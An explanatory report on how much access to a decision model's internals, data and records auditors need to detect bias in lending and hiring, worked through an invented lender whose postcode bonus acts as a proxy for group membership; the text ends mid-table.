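# How much disclosure of an AI system's internals is needed to audit for bias

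## What can be disclosed, and what does a bias audit look for?

Lenders, employers and public bodies often use a statistical model to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A bias audit examines whether those decisions disadvantage a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. The organisation that runs the model holds almost all the information the audit needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the resulting dispute, in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist to protect trade secrets and private data. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, observe that auditors get data mainly on the terms of the organisation they are auditing, whatever the audit requires.

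### The model and its surroundings

A decision model takes in facts about a person, called inputs. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts and in which direction. The model adds up the weighted inputs to get a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. Larger models combine their weights in far more complicated ways, but they also take inputs and return a simple output.

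In machine learning, a computer works out the weights from examples. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs automated hiring tools in the city, covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance to predict or classify more accurately. The output may be a score, tag, ranking or recommendation.

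Besides the model itself, disclosure can cover the training data, which are the records the model learned from, and the outcome the developer trained it to predict. Databases don't record who is a "good borrower", so the developer has to choose something countable, such as default within two years. A different choice would produce different weights. Disclosure can also cover the internal tests that developers usually run before putting a model to use, and the records of its decisions after that.

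An invented lender serves as the example from here on. Its score works like this:

score = annual income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments + 10 if the postcode is in the north of the city

The lender approves every applicant who scores 30 or more. Someone who earns €28,000 and has never missed a payment scores 38 in the north and gets the loan, but would score 28 in the south and be refused. The postcode changes the decision only for people whose income in thousands of euros, minus the penalty for missed payments, is at least 20 but less than 30. Below 20, the northern bonus is too small to bring the score up to 30, and at 30 or above, the applicant is approved without it.

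The lender has had 1,000 applicants, 500 each from group A and group B. It approved 300 from group A and 200 from group B. Group B lives mostly in the south. The formula doesn't refer to either group.

### Measuring a disparity

The parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Goyal and colleagues write it as an equation:

gap = | average of f(x) in one group − average of f(x) in the other |

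Here x stands for a person's inputs and f(x) for the model's prediction. If f(x) is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, each average is an approval rate. The lender approved 300 of 500 applicants in group A (60%) and 200 of 500 in group B (40%), so the parity gap is 20 percentage points. Each average is taken over the people in a group, so the gap depends on both the model and its applicants. In a city where the two groups had similar incomes and payment histories and lived in the same neighborhoods, the same formula would produce almost no gap.

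The impact ratio divides one group's rate by that of the most favoured group. For group B it is 40/60, or 0.67. The same 20-point gap can produce very different ratios. With approval rates of 95% and 75%, the ratio is 0.79, which looks mild even though the lender would be refusing one group five times as often as the other. With rates of 25% and 5%, the ratio is 0.20.

New York's rule requires auditors to calculate the impact ratio separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. If a tool produces scores rather than decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Combinations can reveal larger gaps than sex or ethnicity alone. One of the department's worked examples is a tool that rates job applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women against men is 0.82, and the lowest ratio for any ethnic group is 0.58, but the ratio for Asian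 women is 0.33 because a quarter of them score above the median, compared with three quarters of Hispanic men. However, the example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median, so one more high score would raise their ratio to about 0.44. Auditors may leave any category with less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, provided they explain why and still report its size and rate.

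An audit can compare error rates as well as approval rates. Zaccour and colleagues recall the best-known audit in the field, in which investigators compared how often COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was wrong for different racial groups. That comparison required knowing who went on to reoffend. For the lender, it would require knowing who repaid, which the lender can observe only for the people it approved.

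None of these numbers is a legal finding of discrimination. The law firm Ogletree notes that in American employment law, measuring differences in outcomes is a statistical method, not a separate theory of discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in that field, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the lender's ratio of 0.67 would count as one.

### When a disparity is discrimination

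European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) defines both for racial and ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of that origin. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive applies to public and private bodies in employment, social protection and services available to the public.

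The lender's postcode input is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait. Since group B lives mostly in the south, a bonus for northern postcodes goes mostly to group A.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), a district was a proxy for ethnic origin, though the case involved no algorithm. In 1999 and 2000, an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa put the meters of one mainly Roma district on pylons, six to seven metres up. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, where customers could read them. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she could not check her bills. The company answered that it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission first found indirect discrimination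 and then, after a court annulled that decision, found direct discrimination on the same facts.

The Court of Justice distinguished direct from indirect discrimination by the company's reasons for the practice. If the company introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, it discriminated directly. If it chose districts by their record of tampering, the criterion was neutral on its face but still affected Roma residents in much greater proportion, which would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. The Court also held that the directive protected Nikolova, although she was not Roma.

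The lender's 10 points for a northern postcode could be direct or indirect discrimination, depending on why the formula includes them. Publishing every weight would not show which it is, because the formula is the same in both cases. If a computer chose the weight, the relevant reasons are presumably those of the people who included postcodes among the inputs and left them in.

American law has a similar pair, disparate treatment and disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, removed the disparate-impact standard, known as the "effects test", from its credit regulation. The agency's position, stated on its page for the regulation (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), is that the federal credit statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*,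 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. On the regulator's reading, a lender with a 20-point gap would face no claim under that statute over the gap alone, but evidence that it picked the postcode to keep group B out would still count against it.

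The legal position is less drastic in hiring. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. According to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), liability for disparate impact would remain if the guidelines were rescinded. New York City's impact ratio follows the same guidelines, but the city's rule contains the formula, so it would still apply without them.

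### What an organisation can hand over

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains that an audit tests a claim against evidence, and that the auditor's level of access determines which evidence is available. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a term for the records around a model. Past decisions should be a separate category, for reasons given after the table.

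| Material | What the recipient can do | With the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Submit cases and see the outputs, nothing more | Enter an invented applicant with €28,000 and a southern postcode, and get a refusal |
| White-box access | Inspect and run the model itself, including its weights | Read the formula and find the 10 points for the north |
| Outside-the-box access | Study training data, design documents and internal tests | Look for the reason the postcode went in, and for any test of its effect on group B |
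| Past decisions with group labels | Compare what happened to real applicants | Count 300 approvals in 500 and 200 in 500 |

Casper and colleagues use the term grey-box for access between black-box and white-box, where the auditor sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that these levels are cumulative, so an auditor with white-box access also has everything below it. Outside-the-box access is separate, because an auditor can have all of a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or have its design documents but be unable to query it. Researchers disagree about how much an audit can achieve with black-box access, the weakest level. Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum.

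Records of past decisions show what happened to real applicants. An auditor with black-box access can test the system on invented applicants, but these may not resemble the real ones, on whom the parity gap depends. New York therefore requires "historical data" from a hiring tool's actual use. It accepts test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the published summary must then explain how the auditor obtained the test data.

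The other half of this material is group labels, which record each person's protected group and are often missing. Zaccour and colleagues note that computer scientists tend to assume an auditor will have them, which is reasonable for public benchmark datasets but much less so for a real audit. Even New York's worked example of a CV-screening tool excludes 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity from the calculation, leaving about 2,600.

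Decision data also vary in detail. Zaccour and colleagues distinguish aggregate statistics, individual records that include the model's outputs, and individual records without them. For the lender, the aggregate statistics are four numbers (500, 300, 500 and 200), which are enough to calculate the parity gap and the impact ratio. With individual records, an auditor could also compare applicants from the two groups who have the same income and payment history.

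### Who is asking, and what they want to know

Disclosure can go to the affected person, to an auditor or to a regulator, and they start from very different positions.

A refused applicant sees only the decision in her own case, but European discrimination law gives her some help with proof. Under the directive, if she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. The Court of Justice added in the Bulgarian case that, while she is trying to establish those facts, national courts must ensure that a company's refusal to disclose does not defeat the directive's purpose.

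Auditors can be employees of the organisation, contractors, or outsiders such as academics and journalists. New York bars people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams may see everything inside the model while external researchers often have only black-box access, but outsiders often notice behaviour in real use that controlled tests miss.

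A regulator may have legal power to demand material that a company would not show anyone else. But Zaccour and colleagues suggest that data protection authorities may lack the resources for audits of this kind and typically investigate in other ways.

Any of them may want to know whether there is a disparity, what causes it, whether the organisation can justify it, and whether a less harmful model could serve the same purpose.

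The lender's approval counts show the 20-point disparity but not its cause. The counts would be the same whether the postcode accounted for the whole gap or for very little of it, as it might if group B has lower incomes or more missed payments.

Justification requires evidence about the world outside the model. The Bulgarian company argued that tampering in the district was common knowledge. The Court of Justice did not accept this and said the company had to establish, at the very least, that the tampering had really happened, on what scale, and why a major risk remained some 25 years later. The lender would likewise have to show that northern applicants repay more reliably than southern ones with the same income and payment record, and its formula contains no such evidence.

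Even when a company has a sound justification for a practice, a less harmful alternative may exist. The Bulgarian commission told the Court that other electricity distributors had found different ways to stop tampering and returned their meters to normal height. The Court held that the company's practice was not necessary if a less restrictive measure would work. Otherwise, the national court still had to decide whether the harm to residents was disproportionate to the aim. To test an alternative in the lender's case, someone would have to rebuild the score without the postcode and check how well it predicts repayment, which requires training data or something close to it.

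So the applicant with €28,000 and a southern postcode could learn that a northern address would have got her the loan, without learning how group B fares as a whole. The four counts show an auditor how group B fares, but not why she was turned down.

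## What does a partial description of a model show, and what does it leave out?

The invented lender could publish its whole formula in one line, but some credit models are far larger. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) built one from 518 variables using boosted trees, a technique that adds together many small decision trees. A regulator who received every number in such a model would still struggle to work out how it treats a particular group. She is more likely to work from a partial description, meaning any account of the model that leaves out some of its behaviour, such as a short list of its main factors.

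### How a model becomes a short list

An analyst can shorten a model by fitting a simple formula to its scores. The analyst collects the scores of many applicants, picks a few variables, and uses linear regression to find the weights that bring the formula closest to those scores.

Another way to partially describe a model is to rank its inputs by importance. SHAP, a widely used tool, takes the difference between one applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Averaging the size of each input's share over all applicants gives a ranking for the whole model.

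In both cases, what a reader can learn depends on which factors are listed. Suppose that 80% of the lender's applicants in group A live in the north, against 20% in group B, and that the two groups have the same incomes and payment records. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) is €10,000 for income and 0.5 for missed payments. Income, missed payments and postcode are unrelated to one another. If the average score is 30, the approval rates are close to the lender's 60% and 40%.

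With these figures, income accounts for two thirds of the variation in scores, and missed payments and postcode account for a sixth each. The best one-factor summary is therefore that each extra €1,000 of income adds a point. This is correct but contains no information about the disparity, because incomes are the same in both groups. If the lender gave the 10 points to the south instead, the summary would not change, even though group B would now have the advantage.

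Postcode is a much poorer summary of the scores, but it accounts for the entire 6-point difference between the groups' average scores. The northern bonus adds an average of 8 points in group A and 2 in group B.

A SHAP ranking would include both inputs, with income at about 8 points and postcode at 5. But postcode would also get 5 points in a city where half of each group lived in the north and the lender approved both groups at the same rate. The ranking measures how far an input moves scores, regardless of whose scores go up.

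A description can also match most of a model's decisions and still make the model look fairer than it is. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, discusses this risk.

### Regulating a lender through a summary

Blattner and colleagues use a game between a lender and a regulator to work out what the regulator can achieve with a description like this. The lender wants accurate predictions, so it minimises the average squared difference between predicted and actual repayment. The regulator also values accuracy, but she subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' average scores. She sees only a linear regression of the scores on a few variables, either because the full model is too complex for her to take in or because the lender is protecting a trade secret.

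The regulator first sets the weights that this regression must produce. The lender can then train a model of any complexity, as long as the regression on its scores gives those weights. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will match the weights and, in everything the regression does not capture, do exactly what it would have done without a regulator.

If the hypothetical lender's regulator receives the income summary, she can decide how much income counts, but the northern bonus remains. If she receives the postcode summary and requires a postcode weight of zero, the lender has to remove the bonus or cancel it out, and the 6-point difference disappears.

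Blattner and colleagues give a similar example from hiring. A manager scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether they have gaps in their CV. If the company sees only how the scores relate to degrees, it controls the effect of a degree, but the manager's algorithm can still give CV gaps any weight. If gaps are more common among women, the scores may put women at a disadvantage.

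### When a summary beats a simple model

The regulator could do without summaries by allowing only models simple enough to read in full. She would then control everything the model does, but the lender would predict repayment less accurately.

To compare the two policies, let L(x) be the score that the lender would freely give to a person with inputs x, and R(x) the score that the regulator would ideally give. Let s(x) be the closest approximation to the difference between them that uses only the summary variables, and m(x) the closest approximation to R(x) that a permitted simple model can achieve. The regulator does better with a complex model and a summary when

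average of [L(x) − R(x) − s(x)]² < average of [R(x) − m(x)]²

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is what the regulator loses by simplifying her ideal model. The summary therefore works better if her disagreement with the lender is easier to express in a few variables than her ideal model is. Simple models can work better if the disagreement is very large or hard to describe, or if simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly.

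When the regulator's concern is a difference between groups, the disagreement takes a particular form:

R(x) = L(x) − c × [p(x) − average of p(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that a person with inputs x belongs to the majority group, and c rises with the size of the penalty. Subtracting R(x) from L(x) cancels everything the lender's model has learned about repayment and leaves only the prediction of group membership. The best variables for the summary are therefore those that best predict group membership, even if they matter little for repayment. In the lender's case, that variable is postcode.

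Blattner and colleagues call this kind of summary a "targeted explainer". Their term for a summary that captures as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible is "agnostic explainer". This report uses "targeted description" and "general description" instead.

If the regulator has group labels, she doesn't need a list of factors. She can set the average score for each group and leave everything else to the lender. Blattner and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and others, and extend it to lenders that have no group labels or aren't allowed to use them.

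Requiring a simple model can create a conflict between vendor and buyer where none existed. In another of their examples, a hospital buys a screening tool from a vendor whose patients differ from its own. A flexible model can learn the right risk for every type of patient, which suits both sides. But if the hospital makes the vendor leave out diagnosed heart conditions, the weight on blood pressure has to make up for the missing diagnoses. The best weight depends on the mix of patients, so the vendor's choice may not suit the hospital. This argument doesn't account for errors from training on limited data.

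### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The models predicted whether each person would default within 24 months. They trained the models on 80% of the files and measured the results on the rest. Each summary used five variables, as did the simple model, a linear regression. The lender in the exercise approves anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 85%.

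The figures below come from the May 2024 version of the paper. Both gaps are the majority group's figure minus the minority group's, and the score gap is the difference in average predicted repayment.

| Model | Parity gap (points) | Score gap (points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
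| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The general summary removes most of the parity gap, and the targeted summary removes nearly all of it. They share two variables. The general summary's other three record past trouble with debt, such as the share of a person's accounts that were ever delinquent. The targeted summary instead uses the person's average credit card limit, whether the file shows a recent premium card, and a measure of whether the person tends to pay off the card in full. Blattner and colleagues suggest that these variables reflect access to credit, and with it the historical exclusion of some groups from formal lending.

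The simple model reduced the disparity by more than the 1.0 points given in the paper's introduction. According to the results table, the lender's preferred simple model leaves a gap of 1.8 points, a reduction of about 2.8. The 1.0 figure is the gap that remains under the regulator's preferred simple model. That model is the fairer one to compare with a general summary, since the attraction of a simple model is that the regulator can control it completely. On the parity gap alone, then, a general summary is barely better than a simple model, and its main advantage is accuracy.

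Even that advantage is smaller than it first appears. Blattner and colleagues found that the targeted summary raises the prediction error from 0.0934 to 0.1031, more than halfway to the error of the lender's simple model. They got the same 0.1031 from a regression that used only a commercial credit score. They still describe the loss of predictive power from the summaries as small.

The targeted summary also closes the gap only at the 85% cut-off. Average predicted repayment is still 4.0 points higher for the majority group, a slightly larger gap than under the regulator's simple model. Five variables predict group membership imperfectly, so the part of the model the summary misses still differs between groups. A lender that used another cut-off, or set interest rates by score, could therefore produce a disparity.

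The ranking of the policies stayed the same when the team used ten or twenty variables instead of five. But targeting mattered much less when the regulator was concerned with defaults in a recession. The general summary reduced the prediction error in a simulated downturn from 0.1778 to 0.1564, and the targeted one reduced it only a little further, to 0.1555. Borrowers at risk in a downturn have much the same warning signs in their files as other borrowers who default, so a general summary already covers most of what this regulator needs. Targeting matters more for group differences because the variables most relevant to the regulator's concern are not the ones that most affect the scores.

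### What the result depends on

The regulator has to know in advance what she is looking for. Blattner and colleagues combined all ethnic and racial minorities into a single group, and a summary chosen this way could miss a disparity that affects only one minority group, or a disparity between men and women.

The regulator also needs a lot of data. The lender gives her only five weights and a constant, but to know which weights to require, the regulator in the test first trains her own ideal model on the same credit files. The theory likewise assumes that she knows how the inputs relate to repayment. With only the lender's summary, she could read the weights but could not tell what they should be.

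Blattner and colleagues estimated the group labels in the test by inferring each person's ethnicity from name and address, a standard method in American lending research. The method is more likely to misclassify minority borrowers who live in mostly non-minority areas, and these borrowers tend to have more education and higher incomes. The team considers these errors unlikely to change the overall conclusions.

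Everyone in this test had already obtained a credit card, so the test does not show how the summaries would work for applicants whom lenders usually turn down.

One mathematical assumption is that the summary is linear. A linear summary can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs, such as a postcode that counts only for people on low incomes. Another is that the penalty is proportional to the gap. If the regulator cared much more about large gaps than small ones, the best summary might need variables that predict both group membership and repayment.

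The lender in the game can't lie about its summary. Checking that a description is true is a separate problem.

Finally, the regulator needs a legal basis for penalising a disparity in itself. European rules on indirect discrimination can provide one, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer interprets the federal credit statute as providing one.

### The case for models that people can read

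Blattner and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. A regulator can read a published simple model in full, without having to trust anyone's summary.

Popoola and Sheppard distinguish a fair outcome from fair reasoning. Two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group might both get the loan, even though the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. Their survey also concludes that explanations produced after training cannot certify that a model reasons in the same way about every group. The targeted summary was not meant to certify this, since it constrains average relationships between scores and variables.

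The credit test weakens this position less than its headline result suggests, because the simple model was limited to five of the 518 variables. In an appendix, Blattner and colleagues report that a linear regression on all 518 had a prediction error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the boosted trees. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from discarding variables, and very little from the linear formula.

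Nobody could take in 518 weights at a glance, but in a linear model the difference between two groups' average scores is exactly the sum, over all the inputs, of each weight multiplied by the difference in that input's average. The lender's postcode input, for example, contributes 10 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 6 points. An auditor with the weights and the group averages could therefore trace the whole score gap to particular inputs, without first choosing five of them. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a regulated linear model with all the variables, so it doesn't show how much a regulator would gain by allowing boosted trees instead.

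However, readable weights are not enough by themselves. A reader of the invented lender's formula can't tell that the northern bonus favours one of the two groups without knowing where the groups live.

### Why a list of inputs does not settle the matter

An even shorter description leaves out the weights and lists only the inputs the model uses, or only those it does not use. Goldman Sachs gave the second kind in 2019, after a complaint that a man had received a credit line twenty times as high as his wife's. The bank said that its algorithms "do not know your gender".

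In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that checking a model's inputs does not establish whether it discriminates. She simulated a lender using real mortgage applications from the Boston area. Since the data did not show who later defaulted, she estimated default rates from the lenders' past decisions and public statistics. She then examined three rules regulators might impose on the inputs.

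The simplest rule is to leave out protected traits, but a model can often reconstruct a trait from other information. Gillis could predict applicants' age and marital status from the remaining variables. Leaving out a trait can even widen a disparity, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups. For example, a credit score that excludes rent payments may understate how reliable a group of mostly renters is. A model that includes group membership can adjust for this, while one without it has to treat the same score the same way for everyone. In Gillis's simulation, price disparities could shrink when the model had access to race.

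A stricter rule would remove proxies as well. Gillis objects that there is no agreed definition of a proxy and that people cannot spot the complicated combinations of variables that may act as one. She also found that ordinary credit variables predicted race better than zip codes did, although zip codes are the proxy people usually suspect.

The strictest rule would allow only inputs that a regulator had approved in advance. This would give the regulator more control but wouldn't guarantee smaller disparities. If the approved list contains only traditional credit data, the rule may shut out people without a formal credit history, who disproportionately belong to racial minorities.

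The invented lender could get around a ban on postcodes unintentionally. Suppose it drops the postcode, and its new model gives 10 points to customers of a bank that has branches only in the north. The list of inputs now looks fairer, but the scores hardly change. A regression of the scores on postcode would still show that northerners score higher, because it compares the scores of people in the two areas regardless of which inputs produced them. A targeted description can use variables that are not inputs to the model, including group membership itself, so it can reveal a disparity that a list of inputs does not show.

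Gillis would have regulators test outcomes instead. They would run a lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers, then check whether people in similar positions get similar prices and whether disparities are larger or smaller than under the lender's previous method. She does not set a legal threshold. In an earlier summary of the proposal, *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (2020), she says that the test should separate permissible from impermissible disparities according to whether they come from legitimate differences between people.

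*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* argues on legal grounds for keeping the focus on inputs. It warns that policies aimed at outputs may make illegitimate discrimination easier, or may require corrections that are unlikely to be legally valid. It proposes a statistical test for each input, drawn from American case law on employment discrimination. The test could help decide whether a lender has a good reason for using postcodes. But Gillis's results are evidence against treating a pass as proof that the model produces no disparity, since inputs that look acceptable individually can together reveal a person's group.

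Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) explain in *Regulating Algorithms* that the rules also differ in when they take effect. Regulators write input bans and simple-model requirements before the lender trains a model, so these rules cannot account for what the model ends up doing. Penalties for actual outcomes come after the harm, and they may punish a lender for things beyond its control, such as an unusual mix of applicants. A regulator who examines a trained model before the lender uses it can avoid both problems, but may need access to the training data and the expertise to evaluate a very complex process. A regulator who cannot afford this may do better to measure outcomes.

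## What can a refused applicant learn about bias from an explanation?

Suppose a woman in the south of the city applies to the invented lender. She earns €24,000 and has never missed a payment, so she scores 24, six points below the cut-off, and the lender refuses her. Its letter explaining the decision could list the main reasons for the refusal or give a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat the two together because both pick out only a few of the model's inputs.

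### Listing the principal reasons

American credit rules require lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and in practice lenders give no more than four. The rules don't define a principal reason, but according to Barocas and colleagues, the official commentary suggests two ways to identify them. For each input, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The principal reasons are the inputs on which she falls furthest below that average.

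Suppose the lender's applicants earn €30,000 on average, half live in the north, and half have missed one payment. The average applicant then gets 30 points for income, loses 5 for missed payments and gains 5 for postcode. Compared with that average, the woman is 6 points behind on income and 5 behind on postcode, but 5 ahead on missed payments. Comparing her with applicants who only just passed gives almost the same result, because the average score here is also the cut-off.

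A letter with two reasons would therefore name income and postcode, and a letter with one would name only income. Even the longer letter might not help her much, because the commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. This lender could presumably write "postcode" without adding that northern postcodes earn extra points.

### Computing a counterfactual

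A counterfactual is more precise. The lender could write that the woman would have got the loan if she had earned €6,000 more.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for using counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. A counterfactual can do this without the lender publishing its model or the applicant understanding how the model works. They proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals.

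To produce one, a computer searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that leads to the desired score. It looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score on the altered data, and y′ is the score she needs. The first term grows as f(x′) moves away from y′, and the second measures how much x′ differs from x. The computer raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

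The counterfactual depends heavily on d, the measure of distance, because there is no natural way to compare a change in income with a change of postcode. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median, and adding up the results. They tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score. With a cruder measure, one student's counterfactual included an earlier grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. With the measure they recommend, her counterfactual changed only her test score.

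Under the recommended measure, none of the invented lender's refused applicants would get a letter mentioning postcodes, although the postcode input causes the entire disparity. If incomes follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of €10,000 used earlier, their median absolute deviation is about €6,700, so an extra €6,000 counts as a distance of 0.9. A move from south to north counts as 2, because the input is either 0 or 1 and its median absolute deviation is 0.5. The computer would choose income for this woman and for every other refused applicant, since income always adds more points per unit of distance.

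### Who chooses among the true reasons

The woman would have got the loan with €6,000 more in income. A northern postcode would also have been enough, because it would have raised her score to 34. Only the postcode explanation hints at bias, and the lender decides which explanation to send.

The lender might choose income for a good reason, such as thinking that a raise is more realistic than moving house. Barocas and colleagues argue that such judgements rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

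An explanation that tells a refused applicant what to change assumes that a change in the data corresponds to something she can do. But if the model also counts how long applicants have been in their jobs, someone who changes employer to earn more may lose as many points for her shorter time in the job as she gains for her higher income. Such explanations also assume that the spread of the data shows how hard a change is. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with €5,000 of income and a competitor's with €10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. Lenders also know little about the rest of an applicant's life. She may want a new job for its health insurance, regardless of the effect on her credit score.

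The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same while the applicant follows it, and that moving in the recommended direction will never lower her score. It assumes a yes-or-no decision too, but real lenders also set interest rates. A lender could tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning the different changes that would qualify her for a cheap one.

These problems mostly affect counterfactuals as advice. They have a further weakness as evidence of bias, because good advice leaves out changes the applicant cannot make. A rule that letters may mention only feasible changes would keep ethnic origin out of every letter. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation built around the easiest changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and might convince the applicant that the outcome had been under her control.

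In theory, a refused applicant can learn more about bias from principal reasons than from a counterfactual, because the lender ranks the reasons by how much they counted against her, whether or not she can change them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing tools produce the same kind.

### One case and the whole group

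Suppose the lender sends the woman everything: the formula, her own data and both counterfactuals. She now knows exactly why it refused her. But she would get an identical letter in a city where both groups were spread evenly between north and south and there was no parity gap, so she cannot tell from the letter whether there is a parity gap in her own city.

A model that uses a protected trait directly is easier to detect. In the law school experiment, Wachter and colleagues published counterfactuals for five students. According to their counterfactuals, the two Black students would have reached an average predicted grade if they had scored higher on the test and been white. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the test score. A counterfactual that changes a student's race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but one that changes only the test score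 doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A white student who read only her own explanation would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the model used race.

The pattern is obvious when the five explanations are read together, and pooling explanations could also help the lender's applicants. Suppose a consumer group persuades all 500 refused applicants to share their letters. If the lender used the standard method, the letters would list 500 income shortfalls and no postcodes. If the lender instead had to tell every refused applicant whether a northern postcode would have changed the decision, about 34 of the 200 refused in group A and about 137 of the 300 refused in group B would be told yes. Approving those applicants would bring each group to roughly 335 approvals out of 500 and close the gap.

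This requires someone outside the lender to choose the question, ask it about every applicant, and know which group each applicant belongs to. Letters collected this way amount to a statistical audit. Wachter and colleagues concede that large-scale statistical analysis is probably better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

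Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two purposes that arguments for counterfactuals tend to combine. Recourse means getting a better decision in future. Contestability means having enough information to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. The €6,000 letter gives the woman some recourse but no grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as a basis for contesting decisions, partly because they are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They also point out that the applicant has to detect the error.

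Their remedy is to let applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The woman could resubmit her details with a northern postcode and see the refusal become an approval. This gives applicants a small amount of black-box access, and the lender no longer chooses which reason they see. However, she would have to suspect the postcode before she thought to test it.

Lenders could object that, as Barocas and colleagues note, interactive tools and long lists of counterfactuals may eventually reveal the model. The applicant could work out a formula this simple quickly. She could try different incomes with each postcode, find that approval starts at €30,000 in the south and €20,000 in the north, and calculate the size of the bonus. A limit on the number of tests would protect a larger model better than this one.

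### Do explanations help people notice bias?

A person may see the relevant fact and still not recognise it as a sign of bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* by comparing a model that used gender directly with one that used a proxy for it.

In one study, 350 people in the United States judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each participant saw ten applicants with a model's prediction for each, then ten more after receiving information about bias. The researchers had trained the models on real loans, adding invented genders and universities so that the predictions favoured men. One model used the applicant's gender, which participants could see, while the other used the university, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input raised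 or lowered the prediction.

Participants rated how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the system was fair across genders. The researchers also calculated the impact ratio for women against men in each participant's decisions. The model's own ratio was about 0.67. In the table, a negative change in the rating means that participants saw the system as less fair, and "n.s." means that the change was not statistically significant.

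| What the team added | Gender model: fairness rating | Gender model: women/men ratio | University model: fairness rating | University model: women/men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
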